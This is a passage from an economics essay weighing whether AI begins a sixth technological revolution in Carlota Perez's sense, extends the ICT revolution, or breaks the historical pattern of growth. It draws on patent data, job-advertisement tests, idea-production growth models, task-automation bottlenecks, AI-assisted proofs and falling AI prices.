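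The evidence on newcomers is much less favourable. Fang, Gu and colleagues (*AI Patents in the United States and China*, 2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents and applied it to American patents up to 2023. The share of AI patents held by the top 1 per cent of owners rose from the early 1990s, reaching just over half in the mid-2010s, while concentration in other fields barely changed. IBM and Microsoft were among the leaders in every branch of AI. The top 1 per cent includes more owners as small firms enter, which tends to raise its share. Entry tends to lower the share of a fixed top 50. Even so, an American field led by IBM, Microsoft and Google is hard to reconcile with the replacement of incumbents that Damioli and colleagues describe.

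Patent counts also miss the most important newcomers. WIPO found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, and suggested that the company relies on secrecy and speed instead. Patent counts therefore can't settle whether AI has brought new industry leaders.

Results also depend on what counts as an AI patent. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four methods: keywords, citations of AI research, a WIPO classification and a machine-learning classifier from the American patent office. Another version of the study, *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data*, reports that all four agree on only 1.36 per cent of patents. AI shows the strongest general-purpose characteristics under the keyword method, which Damioli and colleagues also used. Under all four methods, a few firms hold a large share of the patents.

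Counts of AI patents differ just as widely. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 Chinese AI patents granted in 2023, while the data company IFI CLAIMS, in *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), counts 107,279 worldwide in 2025.

### Tests of AI as a general-purpose technology

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, searched about 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 for signs that AI meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. They compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, including blockchain and robotics, and gave each four scores.

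- For wide use, they measured how evenly advertisements mentioning the technology were spread across industries.
- For continuing improvement, they used two scores: the number of research jobs mentioning it, and the share of its advertisements that were for research jobs.
- For follow-on invention, they measured how evenly those research jobs were spread across industries.

In 2019, machine learning ranked first for both the number and the spread of research jobs, but fifth for the spread of all jobs, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and a method of building business software. It was the only one of the four most advertised technologies with more than 10 per cent of its job advertisements in research. In 2010 it would not have looked like a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb and colleagues link the change to 2012, when an image-recognition contest showed the commercial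 value of deep learning.

They found that employers often asked for machine learning together with data science, data mining and similar skills, and concluded that the whole cluster, more than machine learning alone, was the likely general-purpose technology. They also stressed that their method only ranks technologies against one another and sets no threshold for counting as general-purpose.

Tests of generative AI are more recent. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used the range of tasks likely to benefit from language models to judge whether the models could be a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite that work as a sign that AI could spread widely. They add a warning from other economists that such estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Baily and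 colleagues then checked how far AI had actually spread:

- The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, in a representative survey of 200,000 firms.
- The consultancy McKinsey found that 88 per cent did in November 2025, but many of its respondents were large companies.
- The polling firm Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

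AI use still varies widely by sector. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills, compared with an average of 7 per cent across all sectors.

The other two criteria are easier to satisfy. Models have kept improving, and firms have built new products on them, including agents that write and test software or handle medical paperwork. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the potential to be a general-purpose technology, but leave open whether firms will make the organisational changes this requires. In an OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) also find that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria.

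### Breadth of use and a new paradigm

The main objection is that plastics would have passed these tests too. On the test using job advertisements, telecommunications and cloud computing also scored well. Both belong to the ICT revolution, so a high score cannot distinguish a new paradigm from a successful part of the old one. Baily and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the digital revolution is already part of the normal trend in productivity, and that generative AI is the latest form of that revolution.

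Supporters of the new-paradigm reading can accept that the tests are necessary but not sufficient, and return to the question of the input. Plastics were new materials, but they were made largely from oil, and investors still looked to the price of oil. If AI were to computing what plastics were to oil, its cost should mostly follow the cost of computing.

The cost of training AI models has so far fallen much faster than the cost of computing. Baily and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024, a fall of roughly 65 per cent a year. In their example, the price of graphics chips fell by a little over 20 per cent a year. A sceptic can answer that better algorithms are just better software, which the ICT revolution has always produced. Still, we would expect this difference if machine cognition and computing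 are distinct inputs.

The case also depends on a new way of organising work, and there is little evidence of one so far. Li expects software sellers that charge by the number of employees using their product to lose business to AI agents. If that happens, customers will pay for completed work rather than for tools, which may be a sign of such a change. But most American firms do not yet use AI, and those that do have mostly added it to existing jobs.

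The Model T was on sale in 1912, but Ford's moving assembly line was still a year away. Similarly, the absence of a new organising logic four years after ChatGPT is weak evidence against a new revolution. But supporters are still relying on a change that has yet to happen.

### Decades of installation, then a crash

If AI begins a sixth surge, Perez's scheme implies decades of installation, then a crash and institutional reform, before wide deployment. michaelburnett3 dates the start to the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, followed by ChatGPT. In May 2026, michaelburnett3 thought the peak of the frenzy was still to come. If each half of the surge lasts Perez's usual 20 to 30 years, the crash would come between 2040 and 2050, and deployment would end between 2060 and 2080.

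An earlier start would bring these dates forward. Goldfarb and colleagues' account of deep learning suggests a start in 2012, and in Damioli and colleagues' data AI patent families grew by 24.5 per cent that year. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) finds that most of the trend breaks in patenting between 1980 and 2019 came after 2010. If the revolution began in 2012, the crash would fall between 2032 and 2042, and today's heavy investment would come in the middle of installation, where Perez's scheme places the frenzy. A crash in the late 2020s would be hard to reconcile with a 2020 start, because installation would have lasted less than a decade. In the age of mass production, 21 years passed between the Model T and the crash of 1929.

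The case that AI begins a new revolution also depends on how far the ICT revolution has progressed. If Perez is right that its golden age is still to come, a sixth surge now would be too early. Colin's dating, in which computing is already mature, fits the case better, although he does not himself think AI begins a new revolution.

The distribution of profits should change as the surge proceeds. Li calculates that suppliers of chips, storage and equipment make up 47 per cent of the stock-market value of the American AI industry, cloud and network companies 50 per cent, and applications only 3 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for applications in the internet industry. This is the pattern to expect early in an installation period, when most of the money goes to building infrastructure. michaelburnett3 expects a bubble to finance too much of that infrastructure, and argues that the companies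 leading the boom usually don't lead deployment.

Deployment would be slow even after the crash, because other firms would have to reorganise around the technology. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity from information technology came about fifty years later. Earlier kinds of AI spread first among companies that had been digital from the start and had less to reorganise, and Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to spread the same way.

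## The case that AI breaks the historical pattern

Supporters of the late-phase and new-paradigm readings disagree about where AI belongs in Perez's sequence, but both compare it with the five revolutions since 1771. Supporters of the break-in-pattern reading think this comparison is wrong because people did the inventing in all five. Arkwright's mill spun cotton and Intel's microprocessor did arithmetic, but neither could design its own successor. If AI systems take over research, the supply of inventors will no longer depend on the number of people, and the closest precedent will be the shift from farming to industry.

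### Land, labour and machine intelligence

Economic ages can be compared by what limited output in each. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a farming age in which technology hardly changed and land limited how many people could live, so labour was cheap. In the industrial age, people could build as many machines and factories as they could afford, and labour became scarce. Wages rose, and living standards in rich countries have grown about twentyfold. Korinek expects that AI able to do all human cognitive work, together with robots, would end the scarcity of labour too.

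| Age | What limits output | What people can multiply | Value of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Land | People | Low |
| Industry | Labour | Machines and factories | High and rising |
| AI that can do all human work | Perhaps land, raw materials and energy | Machines, including machine intelligence | Likely to fall |

Seen this way, all five of Perez's revolutions belong to the industrial age. Each had its own cheap input, but labour stayed scarce. The growth record fits this view. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones notes that American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The steel, mass-production and ICT revolutions all fall within that period. They transformed what people made and how firms worked, but none permanently raised the rate of growth the way industrialisation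 had.

Before industrialization, there was also a feedback loop in which more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for growing food. The economist Michael Kremer used this loop to explain why population growth sped up over a million years, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The loop stopped working once getting richer no longer led societies to have more children. AI could restart it, because a richer economy can build more machine researchers.

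The comparison rests on only two earlier transitions, the beginnings of farming and industry, even fewer than Perez's five surges. Its supporters therefore rely more on theory than on history.

### Galor's third transition

Oded Galor, a Brown University economist, is known for a theory of growth that covers all of human history. In *The Third Great Transition*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November, Galor (2026) ranks AI with the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Galor begins by asking why rapid advances in AI have not raised productivity growth.

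Galor answers that steady growth can hide a coming change. In the theory, AI advances bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so the growth rates of knowledge and AI capability converge. Productivity then grows at a stable rate, a state economists call balanced growth. But the level of AI capability keeps rising and eventually reaches a cognitive threshold beyond which AI can innovate without people.

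Suppose AI capability stands at 50, the threshold is 100 and capability grows by 5 per cent a year. The economy would look much the same for about 14 years, and then the source of innovation would change. Galor thinks growth could after that either settle at a substantially higher steady rate or keep accelerating.

The theory explains why AI has had little effect on growth so far, but for the same reason it is hard to test. We would see flat productivity growth whether the threshold were two years away, a century away, or nonexistent. Trammell and Korinek similarly say that growth driven by automated research could arrive with little warning in economic data. More useful evidence would come from AI itself, and from what determines whether the results of machine research speed up further machine research.

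### How machine research could speed up growth

Growth economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation of this kind:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the number of ideas added each year, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.5, doubling discoveries takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier ideas mostly serve as tools for finding new ones, and negative if only hard ideas remain to be found.

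Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, a given research effort produces slower growth as ideas accumulate, so effort must keep rising to hold growth steady. When people do the research, effort cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1−φ). If *n* is 1 per cent, ideas grow by 0.5 per cent a year when λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, and by about 1.3 per cent when λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas gradually falls towards zero.

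AI would change what determines *R*. A more productive economy can make more chips and run more AI researchers on them, so research effort rises with the stock of ideas. Assume, for simplicity, that the two rise in proportion. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^(1−φ) = A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if the last exponent is positive, which happens when λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. Each doubling of ideas doubles the number of researchers, and growth speeds up if the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding the next idea. The table shows one case on each side of the threshold, both starting from growth of 2 per cent a year.

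| | λ = 0.5, φ = 0 | λ = 0.9, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/(1−φ) | 0.5 | about 1.3 |
| Effect of each doubling of ideas on the growth rate | falls by 29% | rises by 15% |
| Time for the first doubling | 41 years | 32 years |
| Time for the second | 59 years | 28 years |
| Time for the third | 83 years | 25 years |

In the second case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas after 250 years, which economists call a singularity. Physical limits would prevent this, but growth could become very fast before it reached those limits.

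The acceleration is slow at first, however, and even in the second case growth reaches only 3.3 per cent after a century. The initial size of the machine research force therefore matters as much as the threshold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

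If AI made research effort ten times larger overnight, growth would jump from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent in the first case and about 16 per cent in the second. In the first case, growth would then take nearly seventy years to fall back to 2 per cent. An economy below the threshold could still have a longer and stronger boom than any of Perez's revolutions produced.

Estimates of the ratio run from about a third for the whole economy to well above 1 for computer chips, but they come from human research, and the ratio might differ for research done by AI. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, while a single large AI system might combine the work of many researchers. Developers can also copy their best model, whereas a country that expands its scientific workforce usually has to hire less able people.

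In other theories, growth is limited for different reasons. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so growth has a maximum rate however many researchers there are. Researchers may also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs in daily use. If rivals overtake each invention almost at once, firms have less reason to pay for the next. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating research alone might not transform growth.

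They are more confident about automating production. When machines can build more machines without human workers, the stock of machines can grow from its own output, and research effort grows with it. In their model, this divides the ratio λ/(1−φ) by the share of income that does not go to capital. Today capital earns about a third of income, so the ratio in the first case rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. If automation left land and other natural resources as the only input besides capital, with a 5 per cent share, the ratio would be 10.

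This result counts somewhat against the idea that automated invention breaks the pattern. Robots that can do factory and construction work, including building more robots, may matter more than AI scientists, though AI scientists could speed up the development of such robots.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The model assumes that machines can do all of the research. The main objection is that they will do only part of it, and that the rest will limit how fast research advances. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, sets out this objection for both production and research. It starts from the view that AI is the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, which is closer to the late-phase reading than to the idea of a break.

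Aghion and colleagues build on an observation by the economist William Baumol that sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, including many services, grow. They write that growth is ultimately limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, a co-author, now calls such tasks weak links. For example, a computer can do an enormous calculation in an instant, but a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

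Trammell and Korinek set out the mathematics for production, and the same formula works for research. Suppose research consists of many tasks, and *x* is the effort that goes into each one. Total effort is

R = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is negative. A negative ρ means that the tasks are complements, so a great deal of one cannot fully replace another. Now let machines do a share *b* of the tasks, while *L* people do the others. Even if machine effort is unlimited, total effort cannot exceed

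L × (1−b)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The table gives this limit for a team of 100 people. In the second column, every task needs a fixed amount of effort (ρ is extremely negative). In the third, the team can make up for some shortages by doing more of other tasks (ρ = −1).

| Share of tasks that machines do | Limit with fixed proportions | Limit with some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the work of 100 people | 100 |
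| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | none | none |

If half the tasks are automated, even infinitely fast machines only double or quadruple what the team can do. The gain comes largely from people moving to the remaining tasks. If 99 per cent are automated, the limit is so high that it might not matter for a long time, especially if researchers can substitute one task for another, for example by running fewer experiments and analysing the results more thoroughly.

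In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy assumes that each technological step needs twice as many hours of research as the one before, and that the population grows by 0.7 per cent a year, so it doubles in a century. Without automation, each step would take a century. If machines take over 2.3 per cent of the tasks still done by people each year, the number of people available for each remaining task grows by about 3 per cent a year, and each step takes about 23 years.

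Under partial automation, machines would do 90 per cent of the original tasks after a century, but a step would still take 23 years. Under full automation, Clancy assumes that each step allows ten times as many robot inventors, so a step lasting a century would be followed by one of 20 years, then one of four, then one of less than a year.

History supports the objection. Clancy notes that statistical software, search engines and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have each taken over research tasks, while overall growth has stayed steady or slowed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) reports that Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth. Yet centuries of automation have not produced a growth explosion. Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that AI will make output only 4 per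 cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, as Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

### Can machines remove the weak links?

Those who think AI breaks the historical pattern reply that weak links delay the acceleration but do not prevent it. Jones partly agrees. He writes that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, and he expects AI to change the economy profoundly over several decades. He wrote the essay while at Stanford, and it was already in proof when he began a leave to work for Anthropic in June 2026.

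Trammell and Korinek give a more general reason to expect the links to disappear. People keep inventing new kinds of work, such as web development, which is one reason automation has not run out of human tasks. But people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and once machines have all of them, they can do any new job that a person could do. Rising wages also encourage firms to automate the remaining work. If the cost of robots stays the same as wages rise, robots that were too expensive at first will eventually pay for themselves.

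This reply gives little indication of timing. People might keep doing some tasks because customers prefer a person, as Korinek suggests for childcare, sport and religious services. Research has fewer tasks of that kind, since a new battery works equally well whether a person or an AI designed it. But people may choose to keep control of some steps, such as approving a medical trial or checking an AI system's decisions, and those steps would be weak links.

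Near-term growth depends more on how quickly machines take over tasks than on how many tasks remain. In Clancy's example, if machines took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 2.3 per cent, the number remaining would halve every six to seven years. Growth would be much faster even without full automation, though it would not keep accelerating.

Different assumptions about that pace explain much of the gap between forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, presents an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth then reaches 15 per cent a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI capabilities are already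 exploding, but consider 4 to 5 per cent growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which they say would still be massive.

### Mathematical proofs in 2026

The best evidence that AI can produce important new ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in the same field.

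On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians had long regarded it as one of their most important open problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified it a day later.

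People contributed in different ways to the year's results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. The work took months, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine. Torres (2026) collects his account and others in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

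In the task model, the Riemann proof is partial automation, with an expert choosing the direction. The single-prompt results are much closer to full automation of the work of proving. Even for those, people had usually already asked the question and developed the mathematics the answer depended on. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the Riemann argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

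Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures without waiting for a person or an experiment. The aim is clear too, since mathematicians can state a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis precisely before anyone can prove it. A chemist looking for a better battery has to build and test the candidates, and a drug company may need years of trials to learn whether a treatment is safe. In those fields, much faster thinking would not speed up large parts of the work.

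Checking did not remove every human task in mathematics either. Someone still had to judge whether the formal statement meant the same as the informal one, the first of four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed for a proof like Alpöge's. That took little time. Understanding the Riemann proof will take longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas. That work could become a weak link if later research depends on people understanding earlier results, but it need not if AI systems can build on the proofs directly.

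The proofs are strong evidence that AI can do work that only gifted researchers could do before. They are much weaker evidence for the feedback loop in the growth model, because a theorem about prime numbers does not make AI researchers cheaper to build or run the way discoveries in chip design, AI training and robotics would.

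## Does AI show the marks of earlier revolutions?

Perez's definition of a technological revolution can serve as a checklist. Each of the five revolutions had a key input whose price fell, a new infrastructure, new leading industries, a new common sense about how to run a firm, and a founding event that people recognised only later. These marks support the new-paradigm reading if AI has its own, and the late-phase reading if it shares those of computing and the internet. The checklist is little help in judging the break-in-pattern reading, because people did the inventing in all five cases.

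### The price of AI output

AI's equivalent of the price of coal, oil or microchips is the cost of doing a piece of work to a fixed standard. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Within eighteen months a newer OpenAI model matched that score far more cheaply.

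Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing power, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973. These multiples make sense only as comparisons of proportional rates, so they also imply a rate for computing. The natural logarithm of AI's thirteenfold annual price fall is 2.56. A sixth of that is 0.43, which means that computing power became about 35 per cent cheaper each year.

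| Cost of a job that starts at $100 | If only the price of computing had changed | At the rate Roodman measured |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | $65 | $7.69 |
| After two years | $43 | $0.59 |
| After three years | $28 | $0.05 |

Each year, cheaper computing cut the cost by a factor of about 1.5, and other changes cut it by a further factor of about 8.5. These include better algorithms, small models that can do what only large ones could before, and thinner profits for sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the total fall at five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold to better algorithms after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. On a logarithmic scale, even a threefold yearly fall is about two and a half times as fast as the fall from cheaper computing. The rate varies widely with the test and the level of performance, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged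 from ninefold to 900-fold a year.

On these figures, the price of AI output is falling faster than the price of computing power. But the price of computing power leaves out improvements in ordinary software. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of doing a fixed job on an ordinary computer, which probably also fell faster than the price of computing power.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores, and estimated that prices for models of equal quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, over 2025 and 2026. The difference probably arises because Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers offers across the market. Halving every year is still faster than the 35 per cent decline for computing. However, when Zhu left out benchmarks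 whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimate changed by 0.49 log points a year, which is more than the gap between Zhu's index and the rate for computing.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use many more tokens, and token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This matters for Perez's test because a key input has to look cheap to the people who make investment decisions, and a manager choosing between an AI system and a clerk cares about the cost of the finished job.

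The price firms actually pay per token fell 41 per cent between March and September 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) also reported falling token prices. A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips had moved in opposite directions during the year. On the plastics analogy, the two should move together, so the divergence may count against it. But a few months of divergence could also come from a price war or from customers switching to cheaper models.

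The price evidence favours the new-paradigm reading, though less than the headline rate suggests. Perez's 2017 post *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* lists oil, electricity and plastics as the cheap inputs of the mass-production surge, so plastics became an input of the same surge in which they appeared. Machine cognition could likewise become an input of the ICT revolution, whose cheap inputs, according to Perez, already include information and microelectronics.

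### Infrastructure and leading industries

Canals, railways, motor roads and the internet each made it cheaper to move goods, people or messages, which widened the markets that firms could reach. AI's infrastructure is the data centre. Four American companies alone planned to spend $750 billion on data centres over 2025 and 2026, according to the Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). A data centre resembles a power station more than a railway, because customers reach it through the existing internet, which let ChatGPT gain 700 million weekly users in under three years.

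Supporters of the new-paradigm reading could answer that Perez and Murray Leach ask only for "new or redefined" infrastructure. The steel age reused the railway, with cheap steel rails that carried lines across continents. FreedomLab's *Is a new technological revolution in the making?* (2018), an early argument for an AI-centred revolution, expected 5G mobile networks, and possibly quantum computing, to provide the infrastructure. But chatbots needed neither and spread over ordinary internet connections, so infrastructure so far favours the late-phase reading.

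It is harder to judge whether AI has created new industries as earlier revolutions did. The steel age brought electrical equipment and heavy chemicals, and mass production brought cars, petrochemicals and home appliances. AI has produced an industry of model developers, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, have grown very large. But chip, equipment, cloud and network companies account for 97 per cent of the American AI industry's stock-market value, by Li's calculation, and most of them were already leaders in computing.

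*From Heron of Alexandria to Amazon's Alexa* (Fanti, Guarascio and Moggi, 2022) traces how the spread of microprocessors and the internet turned AI from an academic field into a business in the 1980s and 1990s, when IBM, Hitachi and Toshiba were among the largest investors. Many start-ups entered, but the big technology companies bought the promising ones. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft bought the Canadian developer Maluuba in 2017.

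Neither pattern is decisive this early. In Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), Curry notes that most of the large digital consumer companies were founded in the years around the dot-com crash, including Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. In the previous surge, General Motors remade itself as a consumer business from the 1930s, and Ford almost went bankrupt trying to copy it. If AI has begun a new revolution, some of its eventual leaders may not exist yet.

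A change of leading country would not help show whether AI is a new revolution either, because not every revolution brought one. The centre of innovation moved away from Britain in the steel age, but Britain led the first two revolutions and the United States led the last two.

### How firms organise work

Every paradigm has brought its own idea of good management. The cotton mills introduced timekeeping and the division of labour. Steel companies added cost accounting and brought successive stages of production under one owner. Mass production organised managers in a pyramid, and the ICT revolution later introduced networks and platforms.

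A new logic for AI might put software agents in charge of whole processes, with people setting goals and checking results. Fanti and colleagues, however, argue that AI strengthens lean production and creates a "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into timed steps. With learning software, companies can watch workers more closely, divide processes into smaller pieces and remove bottlenecks. On this account AI extends the existing logic, much as Colin's comparison with Toyota would suggest. But their paper appeared before ChatGPT and describes software for managing people, not agents that do the work themselves.

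Evidence about agents is thinner. In McKinsey's November 2025 survey, 88 per cent of firms used AI, 23 per cent were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent were experimenting with agents. Most of the firms expanding their use were doing so in only one or two departments. According to the Irish Times, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that 95 per cent of the companies they surveyed had earned no return on their spending on generative AI.

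Both surveys are more than a year old, so they do not cover the latest agents. The Census Bureau found that only about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, so at most that share could have reorganised around it. The MIT result also fits the early history of electric motors, when factory owners who kept their old shafts and belts gained little. At present this marker favours the late-phase reading, but it is the one most likely to change.

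### Founding events and hindsight

Few people in 1971 thought that Intel's microprocessor had begun a new age, whereas people named the age of AI almost at once. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Unfolding of a New Era* (2026) reports that the frequency of the phrase "age of AI" in digitised books stayed nearly flat for 200 years and then rose sharply. FreedomLab was predicting an AI-centred revolution four years before ChatGPT.

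This supports Colin's objection that ChatGPT was too well publicised to be a founding event. But if people can recognise such an event only afterwards, nobody in 2026 can show that AI lacks one. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Curry expected the next surge to arrive in the late 2020s and thought biology or new materials were the best candidates, but he added that nobody would know until later.

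| Marker | Earlier revolutions | AI by late 2026 | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap key input | Coal, steel, oil and microchips became cheap enough to guide investment | The cost of a fixed test score falls about thirteenfold a year, but by one measure the cost of a finished task is flat | New-paradigm, moderately |
| Infrastructure | Canals, railways, roads, the internet | Data centres, which customers reach through the existing internet | Late-phase |
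| Leading industries | New industries and often new leading firms | Two large new developers, but established chip and cloud companies hold most of the value | Unclear |
| Organisation of firms | Factory discipline, managerial pyramids, then networks | 23 per cent of surveyed firms were extending the use of agents in late 2025, mostly in one or two departments | Late-phase, for now |
| Founding event | People saw its importance only later | People named the "age of AI" almost at once | Late-phase, weakly |

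The table gives little support to the view that AI is a break in the pattern. The price of AI has fallen faster than any in Roodman and Bye's comparison, which is some sign that AI is unusual, but a fast price fall does not show that machines are taking over invention.

### Is electricity a revolution?

We can test the checklist on electricity, whose place in history scholars still dispute. Roodman and Bye's comparison implies that its price fell by nearly 5 per cent a year in the century to 1973. Perez and Murray Leach list electrical networks among the infrastructures of the steel age, electrical equipment among its new industries, and "distributed power for industry" among its organising principles. Electricity therefore has at least four of the five marks, yet Perez classes it as a branch of heavy engineering.

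Many economists divide the earlier revolutions differently. Fanti and colleagues name steam power, electricity and ICT as the general-purpose technologies of the industrial era, and associate each with a new techno-economic paradigm. Gordon groups electricity with running water and the car in a single revolution that began around 1870 and raised American living standards fastest between 1920 and 1970. Steel is not central to Gordon's scheme.

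Perez gives electricity several roles. The 2024 essay describes it as both a branch of the steel age and a forerunner of what followed, and the 2017 post describes it as a cheap input to mass production. These descriptions are compatible if electricity developed during one revolution and became essential to the next. But anyone who accepts Perez's classification cannot conclude from a high score on the five tests that AI is a new revolution. AI could pass all five and still belong to the ICT revolution, because it depends on microprocessors as electricity depended on steel.

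Under Gordon's broader grouping, AI is also less likely to count as a sixth revolution. If electricity and the car belong to one revolution despite their different inputs and industries, the microprocessor and the language model might also share one. The best precedent for calling AI a new paradigm comes from the economists who treat electricity as a revolution of its own.

### Five cases and their dates

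The dates, like the categories, depend on the researcher's choices. Andrew Tylecote, a British economist whose work on long waves drew on Perez's early papers, starts his revolutions in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945. The last three are almost exactly the years when Perez's golden ages begin, because Tylecote starts from the economic upswing and Perez starts decades earlier, when the technology appears.

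Better data might have settled such differences. Perez and Murray Leach hoped to combine the figures on growth, productivity and industrial change behind the rival schemes. They gave up because the data were scarce and economic historians disagreed even about single industries over short periods. Bertrand Roehner, who reviewed *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* in 2003, suggested adding cases by studying revolutions within single industries, such as the arrival of nylon or the jet airliner. But nylon did not reorganise the whole economy, so it could not confirm a pattern in how economies change.

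Only four surges have run their full course. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating from a run of successes, the chance that the next case follows the same sequence is five in six. Even that is too high, because the rule assumes that the researcher chose the sequence before looking at the cases, and Perez found hers by looking for what the four histories had in common.

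The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who are uncertain about the present reach for stories from history that turn out to have reassuring endings. Perez's completed surges all have such an ending, since a golden age followed each crash. Perez does warn that politics can go wrong, citing the 1930s. But placing AI in the sequence assumes that a recognisable next stage exists, which the break-in-pattern reading denies.

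### The postponed golden age

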